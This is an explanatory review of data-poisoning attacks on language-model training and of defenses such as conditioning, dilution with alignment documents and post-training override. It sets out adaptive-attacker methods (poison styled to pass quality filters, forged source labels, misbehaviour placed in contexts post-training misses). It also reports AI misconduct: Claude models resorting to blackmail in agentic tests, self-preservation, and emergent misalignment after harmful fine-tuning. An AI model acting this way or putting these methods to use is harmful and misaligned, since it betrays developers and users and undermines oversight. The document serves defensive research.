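# Evaluating poison-tolerant training defenses against adaptive attackers

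## What poison-tolerant training is, and what an adaptive attacker knows

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The obvious defense is to find and remove the planted text. A poison-tolerant defense is a training method meant to produce a safe model even when poisoned documents remain in the data. How well such a method can work depends a good deal on whether the attacker knew about it when writing the poison.

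Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, most of it from the open web. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Midtraining is a late stage of base-model training on smaller, higher-quality data. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it as a shift from quantity of text to quality, together with a rapid fall in the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model. Post-training then makes the base model into an assistant, through fine-tuning on example conversations and through reinforcement learning or similar methods that favour better answers over worse ones. Pretraining uses much more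 text than the later stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and about 4 billion for example conversations.

### From description to behaviour

Poisoned examples often demonstrate the unwanted behaviour by pairing a request with a bad answer. Descriptive poison is text planted in training data that describes how an AI model behaves, so that a model trained on it will behave that way. For example, an attacker might place articles written like trade journalism on several websites, reporting that AI assistants tend to leave out the worst figures when they summarise a failing company's accounts. None of the articles would contain a conversation, an instruction or a strange string of characters. If the poison works, an assistant trained on them will leave out the worst figures whenever it summarises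 a failing company's accounts.

A model trained on a description of a behaviour may not learn to perform it. Doing so takes out-of-context learning, also called out-of-context reasoning, in which the model applies a statement from its training data when nothing in the prompt repeats that statement. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including "Pangolin", which answers in German. They then asked the model ordinary questions in English under the name Pangolin and counted German answers as successes. With 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot, accuracy over the seven tasks reached at most 6%, against 2% for the model without fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. When the prompt named only the company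 behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model reached 9%.

Those scores are low, but the models are now old, and accuracy rose with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) trained a later model, GPT-4o, on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, with no sample dialogue. The model could work out at least one chatbot's name from answers typical of that chatbot. When it was later trained towards a chatbot's characteristic behaviour, it also showed more of that behaviour if it had first been trained on the chatbot's description.

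Berglund and colleagues had seen something similar in a small reinforcement-learning experiment, which bears on whether later training can be relied on to undo the effects of poisoned data. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing cheerful film reviews and, ten times as heavily, for answering in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 updates, a model that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time, while an otherwise similar model without those descriptions never found the larger reward. A description can therefore change which behaviour a later stage of training discovers and reinforces, at least where the reward happens to favour that behaviour.

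In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to what people write about AI in general. Posting as TurnTrout (2025), he argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a powerful model trained to predict essays about how powerful models will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He also listed experiments that would test this hypothesis, known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

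Some readers doubted how much the post explains. One commenter cited researchers who had traced a model's stated wish to keep running back to the training passages that most influenced it. The most influential was a script featuring the murderous computer HAL 9000, and the second was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can pick up self-preservation from stories with no AI in them, and removing the HAL script would not prevent that. Another commenter expected much more capable systems to arrive at deception on their own, whatever text they were trained on. Turner replied that he had not meant to keep models ignorant of deception, but worried that training them on the claim that AIs deceive strengthens their tendency to do it.

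Turner later called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but said he thought the mechanism was probably real, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer. Since then the evidence has grown somewhat. Tice and colleagues found in controlled pretraining experiments that documents about AI behaviour shift a model's choices in both directions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it believes internet text about evil, self-preserving AI was the original source of its models' blackmail attempts in tests, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This is a developer's interpretation of its own model, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Turner's hypothesis also concerns text that people wrote in good faith, so it is an inference that attackers could use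 the same mechanism deliberately through descriptive poison.

### Why screening documents one by one is hard

A filter for descriptive poison would have to separate it from a large body of honest writing with much the same content. Novels and films have featured treacherous machines for decades, newspapers report on misbehaving chatbots, and safety researchers publish detailed accounts of models that deceive their testers. Tice and colleagues built a blocklist to remove nearly all of this, covering general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human minds in fiction. It flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. A developer can cut that much if it is willing to lose the honest writing too, some of which is useful, for instance to a model meant to help find faults in other models. A filter may be unable to remove only the planted articles, because a planted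 article and an honest one may match word for word and differ only in who published them and why.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that developers usually train quality filters on proxies such as similarity to Wikipedia or educational value, and apply them to whole documents. Fluent prose containing a false or slanted claim can therefore score well. Such claims can also survive when a developer has another model rewrite web text before training, which is now a common step. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from cruder kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's beliefs survived.

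Reviewers who examine documents one at a time may also miss what a model learns from them together. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises follow-up work in which models learned a concept from many pieces of data, none of which was enough to identify it. Knowing about the attack may not help a reviewer much either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report an attack on post-training data in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked. That attack did not use descriptive poison, so it shows only that telling the judge about an attack is not always enough.

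### Three defenses and the assumption under each

Conditioning means labelling each training document by source or quality, then running the model with the trusted label or no label. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label, and developers hope that behaviour learned from doubtful documents stays tied to the doubtful label. Transformer describes a version in which developers label stories about AI "good" or "bad". According to Transformer, this has an advantage over deleting the bad stories because the model can generalise to bad stories that nobody labelled.

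Early evidence suggests that models can track the reliability of a source. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two fictitious news outlets, and included other training examples that confirmed one outlet more often than the other. When the more reliable outlet was right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's version for new chatbots in 92% of cases. The model only had to recall the description, though, and their early attempts to make it act on the more reliable one were inconclusive. The experimenters also wrote the source names themselves. Conditioning assumes that the label is right, so if a poisoned document carries the trusted label, the model learns its content as trusted.

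Dilution means adding good documents so that the poison is a smaller share of the data, or so that the good documents contradict it. In the most optimistic version, which Transformer takes from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, the developer gives the model a million stories about well-behaved AIs. Researchers usually state the strength of a poisoning attack as the fraction of the data that the attacker must control. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), they therefore expect clean examples to weaken the effect or at worst leave it unchanged. Dilution assumes that the good documents will outweigh the poison, and they must do so on the subject the attacker chose. If that subject is the accounts of failing companies, a million stories about honest AIs may include very few that are relevant.

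Post-training override uses later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to replace behaviour learned in pretraining. It needs no labels or extra pretraining text, and every assistant developer does some post-training anyway. It assumes that the later training reaches every context in which the behaviour could appear.

That assumption has failed at least once without any attacker. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its alignment training consisted of chat, with no agentic tool use (tasks in which the model acts through software instead of only answering). According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. It was not enough in tests where the model worked as an agent, and one model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and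 that post-training had failed to discourage it. A developer can close such a gap once it knows where the gap is. Anthropic has since broadened its training, and reports no blackmail on that test from any Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

### The attacker

An attacker could be anyone from a lone author of blog comments to an engineer on the training team, and a defense that stops one may not stop another. Four things describe an attacker well enough to test these defenses.

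An attacker may know nothing about the defense, may know from published research what kind of method the developer uses, or may know the exact rule that assigns the labels. Graf and colleagues note that projects releasing their data and tools make much of this information public. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

**Access to data.** An outsider can post text on the web for a crawler to collect. Earlier researchers studying this route bought expired web domains that published datasets still pointed to, or edited Wikipedia; Graf and colleagues studied comments on ordinary websites. Poisoning the later stages generally takes more access than this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that such attacks rely on parts of the pipeline that people who only post on the web cannot reach. Banerjee and Aarne compare the outsider's position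 to "spray and pray", because the outsider cannot control whether the poison survives filtering, whereas an insider can study the filters and write the poison to pass them. They allow for some exceptions, since developers also learn from user feedback, which outsiders can supply.

The relevant number of poisoned documents is how many reach the final training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for website comments at about 0.13% by multiplying three probabilities: 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments, 71.9% of the comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites, used a single filtering pipeline, and acknowledge that some sites may have protections they could not see.

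Earlier research found that 250 documents can implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker has chosen, called a trigger. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The figure of 250 may not apply to descriptive poison. Tice and colleagues used millions of synthetic documents, but they were not looking for the smallest number that works.

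An outsider can check whether a draft of the poison passes publicly released filters, but seeing what it does to the finished model is much harder. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and a frontier model takes far more, so an attacker would have to test the poison on a smaller model, and the result might not carry over. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, says testers should vary this kind of feedback. It proposes freezing the defense and, if the attacking team fails, letting that team revise its attack against the frozen version. If revision greatly helps attackers, the note suggests that companies restrict who knows the details of their defenses.

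These four things also determine what an experiment has tested. In a fixed attack, the experimenters choose the poison without regard to the defense. In an adaptive attack, they design the poison around the defense, ideally revising it over several rounds. An experiment in which the poison is fixed but the evaluator knows which inputs to test is easily confused with an adaptive attack. For instance, Clarke and colleagues put the name "Michael" into their poisoned prompts as a trigger, then questioned the trained model with and without it. An evaluator with that knowledge can find bad behaviour that a general safety test would miss, but the test still covers only the poison the experimenters chose.

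An adaptive attacker can try at least three changes against the three defenses. The attacker can write the poison in the style of curated text, so that a quality classifier grades it highly, or falsify its source metadata, so that a label based on origin marks it as coming from a trusted publisher. The attacker can also describe misbehaviour in contexts that post-training does not cover, such as an unusual kind of agentic work, where later training has little chance to replace it.

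## The case that training can tolerate poisoned documents

A developer that cannot find the poisoned documents in its training data can still add good ones, using other models to write billions of tokens of new text. If documents about well-behaved AI systems shape a model more than documents about badly behaved ones, a small share of good text might make an unknown quantity of bad text harmless. Proponents call this practice alignment pretraining, which means choosing pretraining text for its effect on the model's behavior as well as its capabilities.

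Turner makes a version of this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, where he added a notice asking readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He did not want people who are pessimistic about AI to stop publishing, and he doubted that their silence would make a difference, given the trillions of other tokens in a training set. His approach also suits a developer facing an attacker, because the attacker will not stop publishing when asked.

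Other advocates argue that pretraining can convey more detail than later methods. A written statement of principles is short and a fine-tuning set is fairly small, but pretraining can include millions of worked cases. They also think it matters that pretraining comes first. In their view, a base model can play many characters, and post-training narrows these down to one. If early reinforcement learning strengthens a character that only pretends to share the developer's aims, later rewards may not remove it, because it behaves well whenever it expects to be graded. They think this is less likely to happen in a model that already predicts that AI assistants will behave well. One of these advocates conceded that this advantage may fade sooner in very capable models, which learn more from later training.

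### The experiment behind the case

Most of the evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data was designed to differ only in what it contained about AI. The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text, and the filtered model trained on the same text after the blocklist removed most discussion of AI. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. One received misalignment documents, in which an AI facing a high-stakes choice takes an option its developers would not want, such as preserving itself or gaining resources. The other received alignment documents, in which the AI does what its developers would want, often after considering the tempting alternative. Both sets imitated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science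 fiction and film summaries.

To measure the effect, the team put 4,174 questions to each model. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, the model must design its successor and can either give it the goals in the official specification or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. The team also used the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, essays and podcasts to generate the synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. It generated no documents for the 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook, to see whether the effect would spread to them. It asked every question in eight versions, with four wordings and both orders of the answers, because small models often favour the first option.

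All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of training on 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. To study timing, the team trained further models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of them synthetic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last column, the prompt described the finished model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

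| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misalignment documents after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
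| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Alignment documents after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Adding alignment documents lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9% with all the bad text still in place, while removing the bad text and adding nothing lowered it only to 31%. Doing both lowered it to 4%. After post-training, the rate with alignment documents was 7% with filtering and 9% without. This is the most encouraging result in the paper for a developer who cannot identify the poison, because filtering helped very little once the alignment documents were added.

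Post-training did not close the gap between the models. It brought the unfiltered model down to 34% and left the model with alignment documents at 9%. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the latter's rate rose slightly, to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in their post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests and had little to do with deception or power-seeking.

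The team also tested whether later training would weaken the effect. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model for unrelated purposes, which can accidentally damage its safety training. The team trained the finished models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and each model stayed close to the rate it had reached after post-training. In an early draft, the unfiltered model and the model with misalignment documents had returned to their base rates, while those with filtered data or alignment documents stayed well behaved, as if pretraining anchored the model. The pattern disappeared when the team repeated the test with much more data and a slightly different mixture, and the team concluded that it had read too much into the first run. The revised result supports a weaker claim, that good behaviour survives harmless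 fine-tuning, but bad behaviour also survived it.

Ability fell slightly, with average scores on seven benchmarks dropping from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained with alignment documents throughout lost 11 points each on easy science questions and physical common sense. The model trained with misalignment documents throughout lost about as much on common sense, so the likely cause is the extra synthetic text or the reshuffled order of the data, rather than the good behaviour the alignment documents describe.

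### Why proponents see an asymmetry

When equal amounts of each were spread throughout training, alignment documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, and misalignment documents raised it by 6. Misalignment documents had no effect on the rate for held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

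Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what misbehaviour looks like is easier to correct, because post-training then has something definite to suppress. Earlier research on toxic text is consistent with this. The alignment documents used by Tice and colleagues may work similarly, since many of them show the AI considering the bad action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so it had less to draw on when a question described one.

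Few people in the debate recommend filtering out all discussion of AI. When the team announced its results online, one reader argued that the deletions could backfire, because a model that has never read about reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting faults in a task) may still stumble on it during reinforcement learning. Without the context to see that the task is at fault, the model may then draw worse conclusions about what kind of system it is. The team replied that it did not expect to recommend such filtering.

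Adding synthetic documents is also practical. The team generated a billion tokens of them for about $500. Few of an outside attacker's documents will reach the training data, while the developer can add its own directly at whatever stage works best, even after the base model has been trained. Tice and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML, recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities.

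### How the asymmetry fares with a deliberate attacker

Much of the asymmetry depends on timing. When the documents were added only after midtraining, misalignment documents raised the base model's misalignment rate by 29 points and alignment documents lowered it by 44. The effect of alignment documents was therefore about one and a half times as large as that of misalignment documents, down from about six times, and results on the held-out questions were nearly the same. Post-training restored some of the advantage, but the models trained on misalignment documents late still finished at 42% or 43%, worse than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their mechanism to make models worse, and call that effect modest compared with the improvement from alignment documents. That description fits the model trained on misalignment documents throughout much better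 than it fits the models trained on them late.

The finding that late documents are efficient helps whoever can reach the late-stage data, usually the developer. An outsider would struggle to insert as much data as the experiment used, since the late models received about 500 million synthetic tokens, or roughly 700,000 documents of average length. An insider might manage it, and so might anyone who supplies the developer with synthetic text. Fewer documents may also be enough. In most of the runs the rate settled early in midtraining, which the team takes as a sign that much less data could have had a similar effect.

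A more basic gap is that no model trained on both kinds of synthetic document. The alignment documents overcame what the web already contained about AI, most of it written by people who were not trying to influence the model. This is good evidence that a developer can outweigh the generally negative writing about AI, but it does not show that a developer can outweigh planted text. The results on timing suggest that placing the developer's documents after the attacker's would help, but the team did not test this. The misalignment documents were also generic. The team generated them from its own list of questions and did not revise them to get around the alignment documents, as an adaptive attacker would.

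The team wrote the good documents with the test questions in hand, an advantage a real developer would not have. One reader of the announcement guessed that much of the effect came from this close match, and noted that looser material had done worse. The team had also tried 5,219 rewritten works of public-domain fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both sets fell far short of the alignment documents. The team attributed this to density, since most of a story is plot and scenery and perhaps a twentieth as much of it describes how the AI should act. Under either explanation, the result is evidence against the hope that a large number of stories about kind machines would be enough.

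The held-out questions partly address this objection, because the rate on them fell from 40% to 6% even though they had no matching documents. But the textbook covers much the same dangers as the articles, and its questions have the same two-choice form. The alignment documents hardly changed the five main traits on a standard personality test, and Tice and colleagues conclude that their effect on general personality may be fairly narrow. An attacker can choose a behaviour well outside that range. For example, none of the 4,174 questions tests whether a model slants its summaries of a failing company's accounts, so a model could do this every time and still score 9%. If the attacker also ties the behaviour to a trigger, the developer's documents may contain nothing similar.

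The team could afford only one training run per condition, at about $35,000 each, so its margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs. This matters little for the main result, because all six base models trained on alignment documents ended with misalignment rates between 1% and 9%, across three different timings and with or without filtering. The evidence that misalignment documents do little harm is much weaker, because it comes from the single model trained on them throughout. That model's misalignment rate also dropped sharply over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment documents stayed the same, and the team has no explanation for the drop.

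It is also unclear how much alignment documents would add to a better post-training process. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time on the same questions with the same prompt. The comparison is loose because they differ from the team's models in many other ways, but it shows that a developer can reach about 9% on this test by other means. GPT-5.2 made misaligned choices less than 1% of the time, and 99% of the time when the team told it to answer as a misaligned AI. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, so the test is a weak guide to how such a model would act when nobody has laid out the options.

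Tice and colleagues accept most of these limits. Their models were too weak for long tasks or tool use and were trained only on English text, without the reinforcement learning or training in step-by-step reasoning now common at leading developers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up with the same documents. Better experiments on small models would not settle the doubt, also raised in response to Turner's post, that very capable systems will misbehave whatever they have read. One reader of the announcement added that good documents might hide the early signs of this without preventing it. This objection has more force against alignment pretraining as a general cure for misalignment than against its use on descriptive poison, where the bad behaviour comes from the text.

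### When the attacker can also reach fine-tuning

Alignment documents did not reliably protect models against harmful fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently did better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on alignment documents said that a ruler of the world should impose absolute censorship.

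Much milder fine-tuning data can also have a large effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented shipping business, where the model assigns crews to trade routes. They midtrained their largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. On new cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

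A developer who knows which behaviour to correct may also need few examples to weaken it. A model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time. After fine-tuning on data in which 2% of the examples followed the charter, that fell to 46%.

Midtraining had a partial effect on rules that fine-tuning did not cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning, so the model met them only in the midtraining documents. Their largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, against 19% without the charter documents, and a smaller model followed them 37% of the time, against 26%. The gains shrank when the team removed worked demonstrations of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. Poisoned documents that only describe a behavior should be as limited as a developer's good documents that do the same,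 though the poison may need to work only some of the time.

In conversation, the answers from the model that fell to 13% showed knowledge of the rules and agreement with them about as often as answers from the model that still followed them. A developer who only asked it about its principles would have found nothing wrong.

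## The case that an unattacked defense should be presumed weak

Tice and colleagues measured the effect of alignment documents when nobody was trying to defeat those documents. In the neighbouring field of attacks on image classifiers, researchers have repeatedly published defenses that held up in their own tests and failed when someone else attacked them. That history is the main reason to presume that a training defense is weak until somebody has tried hard to break it.

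### Defenses against altered images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small to see. The attacker targets a model that has already been trained, and usually uses its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defenses from that year's ICLR conference. The designers of all nine had claimed their defenses were robust to a white-box attacker, who knows the defense and has full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, random, or too large or small to use. Standard attacks therefore failed against them, even though images that would fool the model still existed. By estimating the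 gradients better, the team defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

Some designers considered a stronger attack but ruled it out. One group, whose defense randomly resized and padded each image, wrote that an attack covering more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the model's accuracy from 33% to zero.

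Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested by their designers against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team re-tested thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and got around every one. For some results from both studies, the table gives the percentage of images that the defended model still classified correctly under attack. The first four rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues. In some rows, the faulty assumption was about how well the original test worked.

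| Defense | Claimed | Re-tested | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 33 | 0 | Attackers cannot allow for so many random choices |
| Cleaning up each image with a generative model | 46 | 9 | Attackers cannot work through such a long computation |
| Coarser encoding of pixel values | 50 | 0 | Attackers need exact gradients |
| The same encoding, with training on attacked images | 80 | 30 | The attack used in training was about as strong as any |
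| Activations that scramble gradients, with training on attacked images | 50 | 0.2 | Attackers depend on the model's own gradients |
| Several models trained to differ from one another | 48 | 0 | Ten steps of attack were enough for a test |
| Several models combined through an error-correcting code | 57 | under 5 | Attacks failed because the model was robust, when the cause was unstable arithmetic |
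| Averaging over blends with other images | 57 | 44 | The test attack took proper account of the blending |
| Detectors trained on attacked images | 55 | 37 | The test attack was aimed at the right target |

Four of the thirteen do not fit the table because their designers or the re-testers used other measures. One was a detector that, according to its designers, caught 71% of attacked images. It compared the model's output on an image with its output on noisy copies, because known attacks left a recognisable pattern in that comparison. Tramèr and colleagues produced attacked images without the pattern, and the detector caught none of them. A filter for poisoned text runs the same risk if its designers tune it only on poisons that earlier experimenters wrote.

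Most of the failures came from faults in the original tests, including some by careful teams. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the detectors in the last row to hold, and thought their designers seemed to have done everything right. But the original test attack was partly aimed at fooling detectors that had no effect on the outcome. For the models trained to differ from one another, running the same kind of attack for longer and with better settings caused most of the loss, cutting accuracy from 48% to 7%.

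These counts are a rough guide to how often a new defense will fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another. But they reported on every defense they chose, and all but one of the design teams confirmed that the attacks worked. Seven failures out of nine is probably the better estimate, because Athalye and colleagues covered all the defenses of one type at a single conference, except two with mathematical proofs and one whose designers claimed only that it would stop attackers without access to the model.

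The two defenses that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. Their designers had tested them with strong attacks and made smaller claims as a result. One still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and the other 15%. Some defenses are therefore as good as their designers say, although other defenses in the nine papers had more impressive reported numbers.

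The pattern has since appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Like the attacks that alter images, these target a model that has already finished training.

### Poisons designed to pass a filter

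Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, ran a similar test on defenses against poisoned training data. They used simple linear classifiers, such as one that separates spam from ordinary email. The defender ran one of five sanitization methods, each of which discarded 5% of the data as unusual before training. One method measured an example's distance from the average of its class, and another measured its distance from its nearest neighbours.

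The older attacks the team tried could not get past these methods. The team then designed three new attacks to evade all five at once, with poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. The spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. All five methods relied on the assumption that a harmful example must look out of place, but an attacker who planned the examples together could make each of them look normal.

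Sanitization tries to remove the poison, so its failure is only indirect evidence about methods that leave the poison in. Regularization, a training penalty that limits how much any single example can affect a model, seems like a natural poison-tolerant defense because a developer can apply it without knowing which examples are poisoned. Koh and colleagues found that more regularization can make a classifier easier to poison, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples. A more flexible model may be able to fit them and still behave normally elsewhere.

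The attacks did not succeed everywhere. They hardly changed the error on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, which agrees with an earlier proof that two of the sanitization methods protect that dataset when the attacker controls little of the data. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose only from 1% to 8%. The experiment also favoured the attacker, who saw the clean training data and the test questions in advance and knew how the defender would train. Koh and colleagues argue that a defender should want to withstand even an attacker who knows all of this. An outsider who plants articles on websites would know much less.

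### What follows for poison-tolerant training

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the model's weights, but argue that any convincing test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its design and training method. By that standard, in a test of conditioning, the attacker should know how the developer assigns labels. In a test of dilution, the attacker should know roughly what the good documents cover, and in a test of post-training override, what kinds of tasks the later training includes. Much of this is public for open models, and employees and contractors know it for closed ones.

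An attacker with this knowledge can target the weakest assumption. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, even against complicated defenses, because usually only one or two components mattered. Against dilution, an attacker would usually choose a subject that the good documents barely cover.

Using several defenses together may help less than it seems. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on combinations of image defenses, including some designed to complement one another. The combinations were not much harder to defeat than the individual defenses. Conditioning, dilution and post-training override rest on different assumptions, so a poison would have to get past a label, a mass of good documents and later training at the same time. That is harder than getting past one of them, but getting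 past one does not obviously make the others more difficult. For example, an article from a trusted source can also cover an obscure subject, with few good documents to dilute it.

Adding a defense can even make a model less robust. In the table, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on its own but only 30% when combined with the coarser encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined model had trained against a comparatively weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one. A developer could make a similar mistake by tuning a mixture of good documents against one convenient set of poisoned ones and then relying on it against others.

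A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show there is no way through, while an attacker needs to find only one. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any attack, it is possible to build a poor defense that stops it. For example, a developer could delete every document that Tice and colleagues generated and pass any test that used those documents as the poison. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defenses, as a basic check, and ask designers to devise new ones for each defense. Automated testing had not removed the need for this. The best tool of the time covered only four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and on two of those it partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely.

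Failed attacks can still be useful evidence. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the detectors in the last row of the table below 37%, and gave reasons to think this was close to the true figure. The defense was simple and showed no sign of merely hiding its gradients. Doubling the number of attack steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered its accuracy by only about one more percentage point. A developer who reports that a poison failed could give similar reasons, such as evidence that more poison, or a rewritten version, also made little difference.

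A defense can still be useful after somebody has found a way around it. Tramèr and colleagues say that the techniques they defeated may have some merit. Presuming that an unattacked defense is weak means expecting its effect to be smaller than claimed. A developer should therefore expect alignment documents to help less against an attacker who knows about them than they did against ordinary web text.

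### Who moves last

A defender of poison-tolerant training can reply that all this history concerns attackers who act after the developer has finished. Someone altering an image starts with the finished model and can keep adjusting the image until the model gets it wrong. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps per image. A poisoner has to publish before training begins, so they cannot test the poison on the model it targets, and the developer can still change the training method after the poison is in the data.

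Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue for this asymmetry in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The poisoners in their study were private people trying to protect themselves. They could use tools such as Fawkes, which has more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey to alter their photographs before posting them, so that a face-recognition model trained on the altered photographs would fail to recognise them in ordinary ones. Once a company has scraped a photograph, however, the user can no longer change it, and the photograph has to fool every model that anyone later trains. A company could train a model specifically on altered photographs. It could also wait for general progress in computer vision, which the researchers found was enough to undo the protection. The researchers conclude that there will be no arms race, because the poisoner cannot respond.

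Other findings support the reply. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites earlier work showing that the success of many poisoning attacks depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Tramèr and colleagues note that attackers who develop their attacks on a separately trained copy of an image model do much worse than attackers with the real one. Even the best attacks developed on a copy typically succeed less than half the time. An outsider who poisons pretraining data always has to develop the attack on some other model.

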